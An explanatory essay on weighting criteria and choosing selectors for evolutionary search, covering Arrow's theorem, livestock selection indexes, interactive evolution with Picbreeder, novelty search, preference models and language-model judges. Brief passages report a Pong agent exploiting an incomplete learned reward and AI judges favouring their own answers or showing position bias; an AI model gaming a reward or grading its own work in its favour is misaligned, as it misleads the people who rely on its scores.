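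In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon replies that scientists could all use the same formula and still disagree, because they could put different numbers into it. Under Bayes's theorem, a theory's probability after an observation is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observation if the theory is true. Suppose the observation has a probability of 0.3 under theory 1 and 0.5 under theory 2. A scientist who had considered the theories 60% and 40% likely gets 0.18 and 0.20, and now prefers theory 2. Another who started with 70% and 30% gets 0.21 and 0.15, and still prefers theory 1.

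In notes for the University of Pittsburgh course *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011*, the lecturer objects to Kuhn calling the criteria "values", because some of them are signs of truth. For example, an inconsistent theory can't be true, whatever anyone values.

Data can determine the weights when the criteria matter only because they predict an outcome people can observe, but not when people value each criterion for its own sake. For example, if the team with the photograph program cared only about how many customers keep using it, they could measure how accuracy and delay affect that number and calculate *w*. They would still have to decide that nothing else mattered.

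### Three criteria as three voters

Okasha also considers the more worrying possibility that no acceptable way of combining the criteria exists. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the candidates, which lets him apply the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about elections. Three new designs illustrate the problem.

| Design | Accuracy | Latency | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 120 ms | 2 GB |
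| Y | 0.94 | 60 ms | 3 GB |
| Z | 0.90 | 90 ms | 1 GB |

Suppose one design counts as better than another if it wins on at least two of three criteria: accuracy, latency and memory. X beats Y on accuracy and memory, Y beats Z on accuracy and latency, and Z beats X on latency and memory. A search that used this rule to replace its current design could go from X to Z to Y and back to X forever, with every step counting as an improvement.

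Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more candidates, no rule for turning separate rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- If one candidate is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
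- No single criterion always overrides the others.

Kuhn's difficulty was too many acceptable rules, whereas the theorem leaves none.

Okasha examines several ways to avoid this problem. Majority voting works if there are only two candidates, as in most of Kuhn's examples, but an evolutionary search has thousands. Scientists could drop the last condition and compare theories on accuracy first, using the other criteria only to break ties. But real data contain errors, so a tiny advantage in accuracy may mean nothing. In the photograph example, a program with an accuracy of 0.9501 would beat one with 0.9500 even if it took an hour per photograph.

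One could also drop the first condition by arguing that some combinations of rankings never occur. That argument is more plausible for a single choice between known theories than for a search, where the rule has to work on candidates nobody has seen.

The most promising way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who noticed that Arrow's rules use very little information. A ranking shows that X is more accurate than Y, but not that the difference is only 0.01. Scores that show the size of the differences within each criterion escape the theorem only if they are also comparable across criteria, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

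With weights of 0.0005 per millisecond and 0.01 per gigabyte, for example, X scores 0.870, Y scores 0.880 and Z scores 0.845. Because each design has a single score, the ranking can't contain a cycle. But somebody has to decide that a gigabyte of memory is worth 20 ms, and a different ratio could produce a different winner. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem in this way brings back Kuhn's, because many rules become acceptable again.

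He also doubts that every criterion allows such scores. People may be able to rank theories by fruitfulness, but it is hard to say what it would mean for one difference in fruitfulness to be twice as large as another. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grading every criterion on a shared scale of verdicts instead. This requires less precision, but whoever grades both 60 ms and an accuracy of 0.94 as "good" is still deciding how the two criteria trade off against each other.

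### How breeders combine traits

Livestock breeders have had a formula for combining traits since the 1940s. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, lists what a breeder must know to use it, starting with the relative economic values of the traits. The aim is to raise the total

H = a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + … + aₙGₙ,

where each G is the animal's genetic value for one trait and each *a* is the economic value of a unit of that trait. In one example for sheep that Hazel cites, a pound of wool is worth 3.4 times as much as a pound of lamb.

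Breeders can't observe an animal's genetic values directly, so they select on an index of measured traits,

I = b₁P₁ + b₂P₂ + … + bₙPₙ.

Kempthorne (1959) gives the equation for the weights that make I correlate best with H. It is

Pb = Ga,

where P is now a matrix that shows how the measured traits vary and vary together, G is the same for the genetic values, and *a* and *b* are the lists of economic values and index weights. The equation separates the two kinds of weight neatly. Statisticians can estimate P and G from data and calculate *b*, but the breeders have to supply *a*.

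Hazel reports that selecting on a properly weighted index is more efficient than selecting for one trait at a time or setting a separate minimum for each trait. Separate minimums are hard constraints, so they reject an animal that falls just short on one trait, however good it is on the rest.

A simplified herd shows what happens when *a* omits something. Suppose there are two traits, milk yield and fertility, both measured in standard deviations and uncorrelated in the cows' records. Let the genetic variances be 0.30 for milk and 0.05 for fertility, with a covariance of −0.05 because genes that raise one tend to lower the other. The equation then gives

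b_milk = 0.30 a_milk − 0.05 a_fertility,

b_fertility = −0.05 a_milk + 0.05 a_fertility.

If the breeders give milk a value of 1 and fertility a value of 0, the index weight for fertility is −0.05. This slightly lowers the scores of fertile cows, because poor fertility is weak evidence of genes for high yield. If the breeders value the traits equally, the weight for fertility is zero, and fertility still declines as yield rises. To keep fertility steady, they would have to value it 3.5 times as highly as milk, and yield would improve about 40% more slowly than if they selected for milk alone.

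Similarly, selecting American Holstein cows for milk seems to have reduced their fertility. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019), annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow, but the cows of 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive. From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept an unselected group of Holsteins under the same management as a group it bred for milk. Fertility declined only in the selected group, so management can't explain the difference.

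Breeders already had a way to combine traits, since Hazel had published his method two decades before the decline began. They mostly left fertility out because they expected better management to make up for any genetic loss, as *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* recounts. Fertility was also hard to measure. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits* describes the difficulty of finding a measure that doesn't depend on farmers' decisions, such as when to inseminate.

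Denmark, Finland and Sweden added fertility to their index in 1994, and the United States began evaluating bulls on their daughters' pregnancy rate in 2003. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that this rate has risen in the US since 2000, and names the shift away from selecting for milk alone as a key cause. Better management has also helped, so only part of the recovery is due to the wider index.

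The pregnancy rate is itself a proxy. According to *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes*, it can rise because cows ovulate sooner after calving, or because clearer signs of heat lead farmers to inseminate them more often. The main US index, lifetime net merit, now combines many traits into a prediction of each animal's total economic value, so it would give no weight to a trait that matters to the cow but not to the farm's income.

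### Experts against simple formulas

Even when weights are hard to choose, letting experts look at all the measurements and judge each candidate as a whole may not be safer than using a formula. Paul Meehl reviewed studies in 1954 that compared experts' predictions with statistical formulas, and found that the formulas generally did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found no study in which experts outperformed a formula when both used the same recorded information.

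Dawes also found that the weights barely needed to be good. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four comparisons, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
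| First-year graduate grades, by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random weights had the right signs, so a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. The fitted weights came from one group of people and were tested on another. They beat equal weights only in the first row, where the data covered 861 patients. The student grades data covered 90 people and 10 variables, and Dawes says fitting needs at least 15 to 20 people per variable.

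The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students in that study, because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year. Even the best formula there left most of the variation in later ratings unexplained. However, the pattern is consistent across the four comparisons.

According to Dawes, experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find into an overall judgment. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated overall severity. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival.

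Part of the reason is that a formula treats the same case the same way every time, which is how a formula built only to imitate the judges can beat them. Also, moderately wrong weights often give nearly the right ranking. If two measurements X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the first formula gives Y four times as much weight relative to X as the second does.

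The measurements need a common scale before they are combined. Applicants' test scores ranged from about 500 to 800 and their grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0, so adding the two would make grades almost irrelevant. For an evolutionary search, fixing the scale in advance is safer, because a scale based on the spread of the current candidates' measurements would change the trade-off between them as the candidates evolved.

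In the one published exception that Dawes knew of, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, against 72% for formulas that imitated them. But when another researcher corrected for some extreme values in the data, 72% of the formulas beat the officer they imitated. Comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities was right 80% of the time.

These studies all had an outcome to predict, so they can't show that a formula is better at deciding what people should want. Dawes's example of that kind of decision is a 1974 dispute over ammunition for the Denver police. The police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them and arrived at three criteria: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics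 experts then rated the bullets on each.

The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight stopping effectiveness, injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all three criteria, and the city adopted it. Preferring it to the standard bullet required no weights, but choosing among the eight bullets on the Pareto front for stopping effectiveness and harm did. Equal weights may have been a good choice, but they weren't neutral, because the ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the weights in effect counted harm twice and stopping effectiveness once.

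Dawes's argument for rough weights also applies less well to evolutionary search. His formulas ranked people, firms and bullets that already existed, whereas a search creates new candidates to suit the weights. Suppose a program has 10 units of computing time to divide between X and Y, and the true value is 2X + Y. A search that maximizes X + 2Y will give all 10 units to Y. The two formulas have the same 0.80 correlation as before, but the result has a true value of 10, the lowest possible when all the time is used. Giving all 10 units to X would produce the highest possible value, 20.

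## Selection by people who can recognise quality but not define it

Weighted sums, limits and breeding indexes all depend on measurements, but nobody has a measure of how well a logo suits a bakery. The bakery's owner can still look at a dozen logos and pick the best two. Interactive evolution relies on that ability, using a person in place of the fitness function.

### From biomorphs to Picbreeder

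The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind, which he described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It drew branching figures called biomorphs, whose genes set the number and angles of their branches. Dawkins chose a figure he liked, the program mutated its genes to make a new batch, and after enough rounds some looked like insects. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims applied a similar method to equations that calculate a colour for every point in a picture. Users guided his system by assigning fitness to the images and marking their favourites, according to *Breaking the Mould* (2020).

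Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on interactive evolution. Many were about art and music, but engineers had also used it to fit hearing aids, where only the wearer knows how a setting sounds. In one experiment, people had to light a computer-generated figure to give a particular impression, either by setting the lights by hand or by choosing among evolved versions. Choosing helped amateurs but made no significant difference to experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights themselves. Interactive evolution therefore seems most useful to people who can judge a result but can't produce it.

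Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors could breed new pictures from each other's, so a lineage could continue after the person who started it lost interest. By 2011 they had published more than 7,000 pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*).

### One session, step by step

A small neural network draws each Picbreeder picture. For every point, it takes the coordinates *x* and *y* and the distance *d* from the centre, and returns a brightness or a colour. Each neuron applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A bell curve centred on zero has the same value at *x* and −*x*, so one neuron can make a whole picture symmetrical.

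A session goes as follows:

1. The visitor starts with 15 simple random pictures, or opens a picture that someone else has published and gets 15 mutated versions of it.
2. The visitor clicks on one or more pictures to be the parents.
3. The system copies the parents' networks with small random changes to the connection weights, and sometimes adds a neuron or a connection. If there are several parents, it also mixes their networks.
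4. The visitor sees the new pictures and chooses again.
5. When a picture seems good enough, the visitor publishes it, and anyone can breed from it.

One user bred a picture known as the Eye in 12 generations, choosing from at most 180 pictures. Woolley and Stanley (2011) reproduce the sequence in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, and nothing in about the first seven generations looks like an eye. The user was not trying to make an eye and kept choosing pictures that appealed. Similarly, the ancestors of the site's well-known skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

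### An argument for human selection

The argument for leaving selection to people has three premises:

1. People reliably recognise the quality that matters.
2. They can't state a rule for it.
3. Nothing that a machine can measure tracks the quality as well as their verdicts do.

If all of these are true, people must do the selecting.

The reliability of human judgements is easy to overestimate. Takagi accepts that a person's preferences and ratings both drift during a session, but cites simulations, based on measured drift, in which the drift had little effect on the search. Powers, Pell and Bongard got a less reassuring result in *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization* (2020). Their program asks a person whether one candidate is better than another, sorts the candidates by the answers, and turns each position into a score that any standard search method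 can use. They simulated the person with a known fitness function and tried all 312 combinations of 13 search methods and 24 problems.

When the simulated person was always right, 12 of the 13 methods did at least as well as they did with the real scores. When 5% of the answers were wrong, results were significantly worse for 34% of the combinations. Errors add up because placing one candidate among 5,000 takes about 12 comparisons, even with efficient sorting, and the chance of 12 correct answers in a row at that error rate is 54%.

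This simulated person probably makes too many mistakes, as Powers and colleagues acknowledge, because real people make fewer when one candidate is much better than the other. The 34% is also hard to interpret, because about half of the combinations did significantly better when the answers were coin tosses than with the real scores. The safest reading is that people are reliable enough to tell good candidates from bad ones, but not to rank thousands of similar ones.

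The classic argument for the second premise, that people can't state a rule, comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how. He called this tacit knowledge. Polanyi also considered the kits of noses, mouths and other features that police use to build a likeness from a witness's memory. A kit recovers some of what the witness knows, but the witness still can't say how they match its features to the memory. Researchers later used interactive evolution to build these likenesses.

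The philosopher John McDowell made a stronger claim about moral judgement in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). Polanyi's witness may be following a rule without being able to put it into words, but McDowell argued that no set of rules for acting well would be adequate, because there will always be cases where applying them mechanically seems wrong. If that is also true of logos, interviewing the bakery owner more patiently will never produce a complete criterion, but it could produce a useful part of one. Software maintainers put much of their judgement of a patch into rubrics, though it took them more than 40 hours per task.

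Lehman and Miikkulainen's *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* provides a small test of whether a measurement can do as well as people. They began with pictures that an algorithm had evolved for rare combinations of features such as symmetry and brightness, on the theory that rare combinations look impressive. Paid raters liked the best of these more than the best random pictures. Ten generations of selection by people then raised the ratings significantly further, so the formula had captured only some of what people like.

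Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) had similar trouble measuring what Picbreeder's visitors had achieved. They repeated the experiment, replacing the visitors with AI models that can interpret images, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human collection struck them as more evocative and diverse, so they devised measures to capture the difference. The table shows three of these measures, and higher is better for each.

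| Who selected | Match to 1,824 common nouns | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| AI model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI model given 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With 1,000 personalities, the AI model nearly matched people on two measures and slightly beat them on the third. But noisy, unrecognisable patterns made up 10 to 20% of the collections bred with many personalities. The measures barely reflected this fault, though anyone can see it. Better measures may exist, and the model dates from 2025.

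A more basic weakness of the argument is that a machine may be able to learn to recognise what people can. A model trained on thousands of the owner's choices wouldn't need a stated rule. The argument therefore shows at most that people have to supply the verdicts at some stage, and it leaves open whether a model trained on those verdicts can do the selecting.

### When the score falls on the way to the goal

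A person may also be useful for judging the steps toward a good result, because a criterion that accurately measures the finished product can be wrong for every step before it.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when the wearer pulls them apart. To get free, the wearer has to push the fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. Researchers call such a problem deceptive because the score falls along the only route to the goal, so a search that keeps the best scores never takes that route.

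Suppose a robot in a maze scores better the closer it ends up to the exit. It is in a dead end two metres from the exit, behind a wall, and the only way out leads past a point ten metres from the exit. Selection will discard any robot that sets off in the right direction, because it scores worse than one that stays put. This score misleads the search, unlike the silent combination lock, which provided no information.

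Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. Its score is the average distance to the *k* most similar behaviours seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)],

where μ₁ to μ_k are those behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops. If the three nearest earlier stopping places are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, its score with *k* = 3 is 2. Once many robots have stopped in the same dead end, another one that stops there scores almost nothing, so selection favours robots that get out.

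Novelty search solved the mazes in significantly fewer evaluations than a search for closeness to the exit. It also evolved two-legged robots that walked further than those selected for distance. A computer can calculate novelty, but somebody must first decide which differences count. Comparing where robots stop is sensible for a maze, but among all possible pictures there are endless varieties of noise that would count as new. Novelty search tends to find little of use in such large spaces.

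### Trying to breed the same pictures again

Woolley and Stanley's failed attempts to re-create the skull were part of a larger experiment to test whether deception could explain Picbreeder's success. They made six of its pictures targets for an automatic search that used the same kind of network and evolutionary algorithm. The search had 150 pictures per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15, and ran for up to 30,000 generations.

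The score compared each picture with the target, using the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For a feature with value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the difference was

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|),

and the fitness was 1 minus the square of the average difference. A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75. Each target had 20 runs.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Connections in original network | Average connections when successful |
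|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley used the simplest target to check whether a poor score explained the failures. They supplied the right network structure and left only its five weights to evolve, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a better measure of resemblance would make things worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would be penalised more. Even the successful runs ended up with larger networks than necessary, because the search built up the picture piece by piece and added a little structure for each piece.

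The experiment changed two things at once, which weakens it as evidence for human selection. It replaced the person with a formula, and it replaced an open-ended search, in which any of countless good pictures would have been acceptable, with a search for a fixed target. People do badly with fixed targets too. Woolley and Stanley report that visitors who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture often found it frustrating, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. The results therefore support searching without a fixed target more directly than they support human selection.

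### Two networks that draw the same skull

Evolution with a matching score could not reproduce the skull, but gradient descent, another automatic method, can. Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts all the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the network behind the skull into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and used gradient descent to train it to produce the right colour at every point, which resulted in a skull that looks identical to the first.

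The two networks that draw the skull are very different inside. Each neuron has a value at every point in the image, so Kumar and colleagues could display it as a picture. In the network from Picbreeder, symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network just distorts the skull.

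Human selection could plausibly produce this tidiness. Visitors see only mutated copies of what they chose, so a network whose mutations make sense gives them more to like. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers a similar explanation. But Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training, or that gradient descent must produce such disorder. They studied three pictures in depth, and their suggestion that large AI models have the same flaw rests largely on analogy.

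The comparison also doesn't show that a person was necessary. The Picbreeder network also grew from a small one, had no fixed target and ended up with unusually sparse wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept that wiring, randomised the other weights and retrained the network, which became partly organised. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw a butterfly while also rewarding regular patterns in their neurons. Gradient descent then produced much more orderly networks without anyone selecting them. Earle and colleagues' project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, shows a skull that an AI model bred by selection. Changing the weights of the skull's network does less damage than in the conventionally trained network, but it doesn't control recognisable features as it does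 in the human-bred one.

### Human choice combined with novelty search

A second experiment by Woolley and Stanley, from 2012, gives better evidence for what a person adds, because everyone had the same goal, which was to evolve a robot that could get through a maze. The user saw the paths of a panel of robots, selected the promising ones and chose one of three operations. "Step" bred from them in the ordinary way. "Novelty" ran a novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, and showed a panel of new behaviours. "Optimize" ran an ordinary search for closeness to the exit.

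Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions for a medium maze and five for a hard one. The table gives the number of robots evaluated before one reached the exit, averaged over 30 runs of each method.

| What guided the search | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Progress along the correct path | 22,594 | 26,954 |
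| Novelty | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Human choice, with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |

Users made about 30 choices per run, or one for every 220 to 230 robots evaluated, and took five to seven minutes on average. They used "Novelty" more than either of the other operations.

The users could also see the whole maze, which seems an unfair advantage. Woolley and Stanley addressed this by including the score for progress along the correct path, which builds the route into the criterion, and users still needed less than a third as many evaluations. They may have noticed signs that the score left out, such as a robot that doubled back before continuing in the right direction. However, another formula might have included those signs, and six specialists with two mazes are a small sample. People also have a good feel for movement through a maze, which they may lack for a scheduling rule or an enzyme.

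### What it costs to ask people

The novelty experiment needed little human attention, but most interactive systems need a person in every generation, and people tire after 10 or 20 generations. Takagi notes that populations also have to be small, because a screen holds only so many pictures. Sounds and films limit the population further, since the user has to play them one after another and remember the earlier ones. With few candidates, a search can easily miss good ones that a larger population would have included.

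Picbreeder overcame the limit on generations by sharing the work among its visitors. By 2011 they had gone through more than 140,000 generations, or about 20 for each published picture, yet the butterfly's ancestry is 90 generations long. Sharing also avoids the need to reconcile people's tastes, because visitors who disagree can breed from the same picture in different directions. But this approach relies on volunteers who enjoy the task. Secretan and colleagues report that the site had almost 90,000 visits and that most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything.

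Lehman and Miikkulainen paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, five cents to rate nine pictures from 1 to 5. Five workers rated each generation, so a run of ten generations cost $2.50. The whole study used 726 workers and 2,300 sets of ratings, which comes to $115 before any fees. The method worked even on the dull task of arranging the same four images on a page, where the final layouts got significantly higher ratings than the first ones.

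Workers often disagreed, and averaging their ratings favoured mediocre pictures. If five workers rate one picture 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, the second has the higher average, 3.6 against 3.4, although three of the five prefer the first. Lehman and Miikkulainen therefore gave each picture offspring in proportion to the number of workers who rated it highest.

Paying a crowd also loses the continuity that Picbreeder users had. Of the 620 workers who rated evolved pictures in the first two experiments, 419 did so only once. They never saw the results of their choices, so they couldn't notice a promising accident and follow it for several generations, as the person who bred the Eye did.

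The price also limits how far a crowd can replace automatic evaluation. At the same rates, having five workers rate every picture in one of the 30,000-generation attempts at the skull would cost about $125,000. Lehman and Miikkulainen point out that human judgement doesn't get cheaper as computers improve.

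## Replacing the human selector with a learned evaluator

A learned evaluator, a model that predicts people's ratings, could judge every picture in a long search for far less than a paid crowd would charge. People still have to give it judgments to learn from or instructions to follow, but they don't have to look at every candidate. It may predict their judgments badly on the candidates a search produces, even if it predicts them well on the candidates they have seen.

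### Turning choices into scores

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that turns choices between pairs into scores. It assumes that each candidate *i* has a hidden score s_i, and that the probability of an expert preferring *i* to *j* is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

If an expert prefers A to B three times in four, then e^(−(s_A − s_B)) must equal 1/3, so the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If B beats C by the same margin, the formula predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared them. This prediction is possible because all the options are scored on a single scale, which also rules out cycles such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

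With many candidates, a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI systems that propose research ideas. In the study, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons without knowing which system had written which idea, and a tie counted as half a win for each side. Experts who judged the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time on overall quality. Yet the ranking of the systems barely changed when the team recalculated it from random halves of the panel, so many unreliable choices can still produce a stable score.

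A search also needs scores for candidates that nobody has compared. For this, Google Cloud recommends logistic regression, which fits a formula that predicts an expert's choices from measured features. Suppose the bakery's owner picks the better of two logos 200 times, and a program records each logo's number of colours and its legibility at a small size, from 0 to 1. The regression might give

score = 2 × legibility − 0.4 × colours.

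A two-colour logo with a legibility of 0.9 then scores 1.0, and a five-colour logo with a legibility of 0.8 scores −0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference of 1.4 means the owner would pick the first logo about 80% of the time.

This score takes little effort to compute and is repeatable, but it uses only the features someone thought to measure. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided that limit by training a neural network to predict people's choices directly. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one, and the robot learned by trial and error to earn a high score from the network. It learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

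Christiano's team kept asking people to choose between new clips as the robot improved. When the team collected all the choices in advance, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. This happened because the network had learned only part of what people wanted, and the system optimized that part.

### Preference models, judges and rubrics

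A network trained on people's choices is usually called a preference model. A cheaper option is a language-model judge, which is an existing language model with instructions to grade a candidate or pick the better of two. The third option is a rubric, like the ones that software maintainers wrote for FrontierCode. In the simplest version, a judge decides whether the candidate meets each requirement, and the score is

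R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

where s_k is 1 if the candidate meets requirement *k* and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a candidate that meets only the first and third requirements scores 0.7.

| Evaluator | What people still supply | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Many choices between pairs, and more as the candidates change | Qualities that hardly varied among the pairs |
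| Language-model judge | Instructions, and a sample of expert verdicts to test it against | Preferences that the instructions leave out |
| Rubric | Requirements and weights, often separately for every task | Faults that no requirement mentions |

Judges need the least human work, but they still need to be checked against a sample of expert verdicts. Checking only that a judge gives the same answer twice is a weak test, because a judge that always picked the first candidate would pass it and still be useless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 models and 541,000 verdicts, and reports that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the candidates affected the result. Bias towards longer answers is less of a worry than it used to be, since none of the 21 models showed more than a tiny amount.

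### How well they agree with experts

Experts disagree, so a fair test compares a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement among themselves. OpenAI has built two large benchmarks that allow this. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained a model based on GPT-5 to make them. In HealthBench, physicians and a model decide whether answers to medical questions meet written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses about 61,000 of the physicians' verdicts. The table adds a newer test from *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), in which models judged advice on improving user interfaces.

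| What the graders judged | Model and experts | Experts among themselves | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval) | 65.7% | 70.8% | Agreement, with half credit when one grader calls a tie |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 55–75% | 55–75% | Agreement |
| Interface advice, GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.48 | 0.724 | Cohen's kappa |
| Interface advice, GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.591 | 0.724 | Cohen's kappa |

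The gap of five points on GDPval is larger than it looks. Without ties, coin tosses would agree with an expert half the time, so the model gets only about three-quarters as far above chance as a second expert does. Cohen's kappa makes this kind of correction directly:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For example, HealthBench's physicians gave a pass in 77% of their verdicts. Two graders who each passed 77% of answers at random would agree 64.6% of the time, and two who agreed 80% of the time would have a kappa of only about 0.44. For every judge in *Reliability without Validity*, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than the corrected figure. Legal work gives a better-than-average result. In *LexRubric* (2026), a fairly small open model applied rubrics to legal answers and agreed with three experts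 79% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.589.

Both experts and models are least consistent when comparing candidates of similar quality. HealthBench's physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. On GDPval, agreement was highest for the weaker AI models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. A successful search soon fills its population with good candidates that resemble each other, so a learned evaluator has less consistent verdicts to learn from for the comparisons that matter late in the search.

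Clearer questions with more context remove a little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

Picking the best candidate may be easier for a judge than ranking the rest. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare four AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had asked at work. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74 to 77% of the time. Three of the systems then judged the same pairs, and they generally agreed with the physicians that the fourth, a specialised tool called OpenEvidence, was best. (Its maker sent out the survey, though the physicians didn't know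 which system had written which answer.)

The judges did much worse at ranking all four systems. Rating four systems on five qualities, such as accuracy, gives 30 pairs to order. If there were no ties, the reported correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' order on 22 pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 on 19, and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, on only 12. Combining the three judges matched it on 14. OpenAI's GDPval grader was also less accurate on the work of capable OpenAI models. Such self-preference is a particular problem for a search in which one model both writes and judges the variants.

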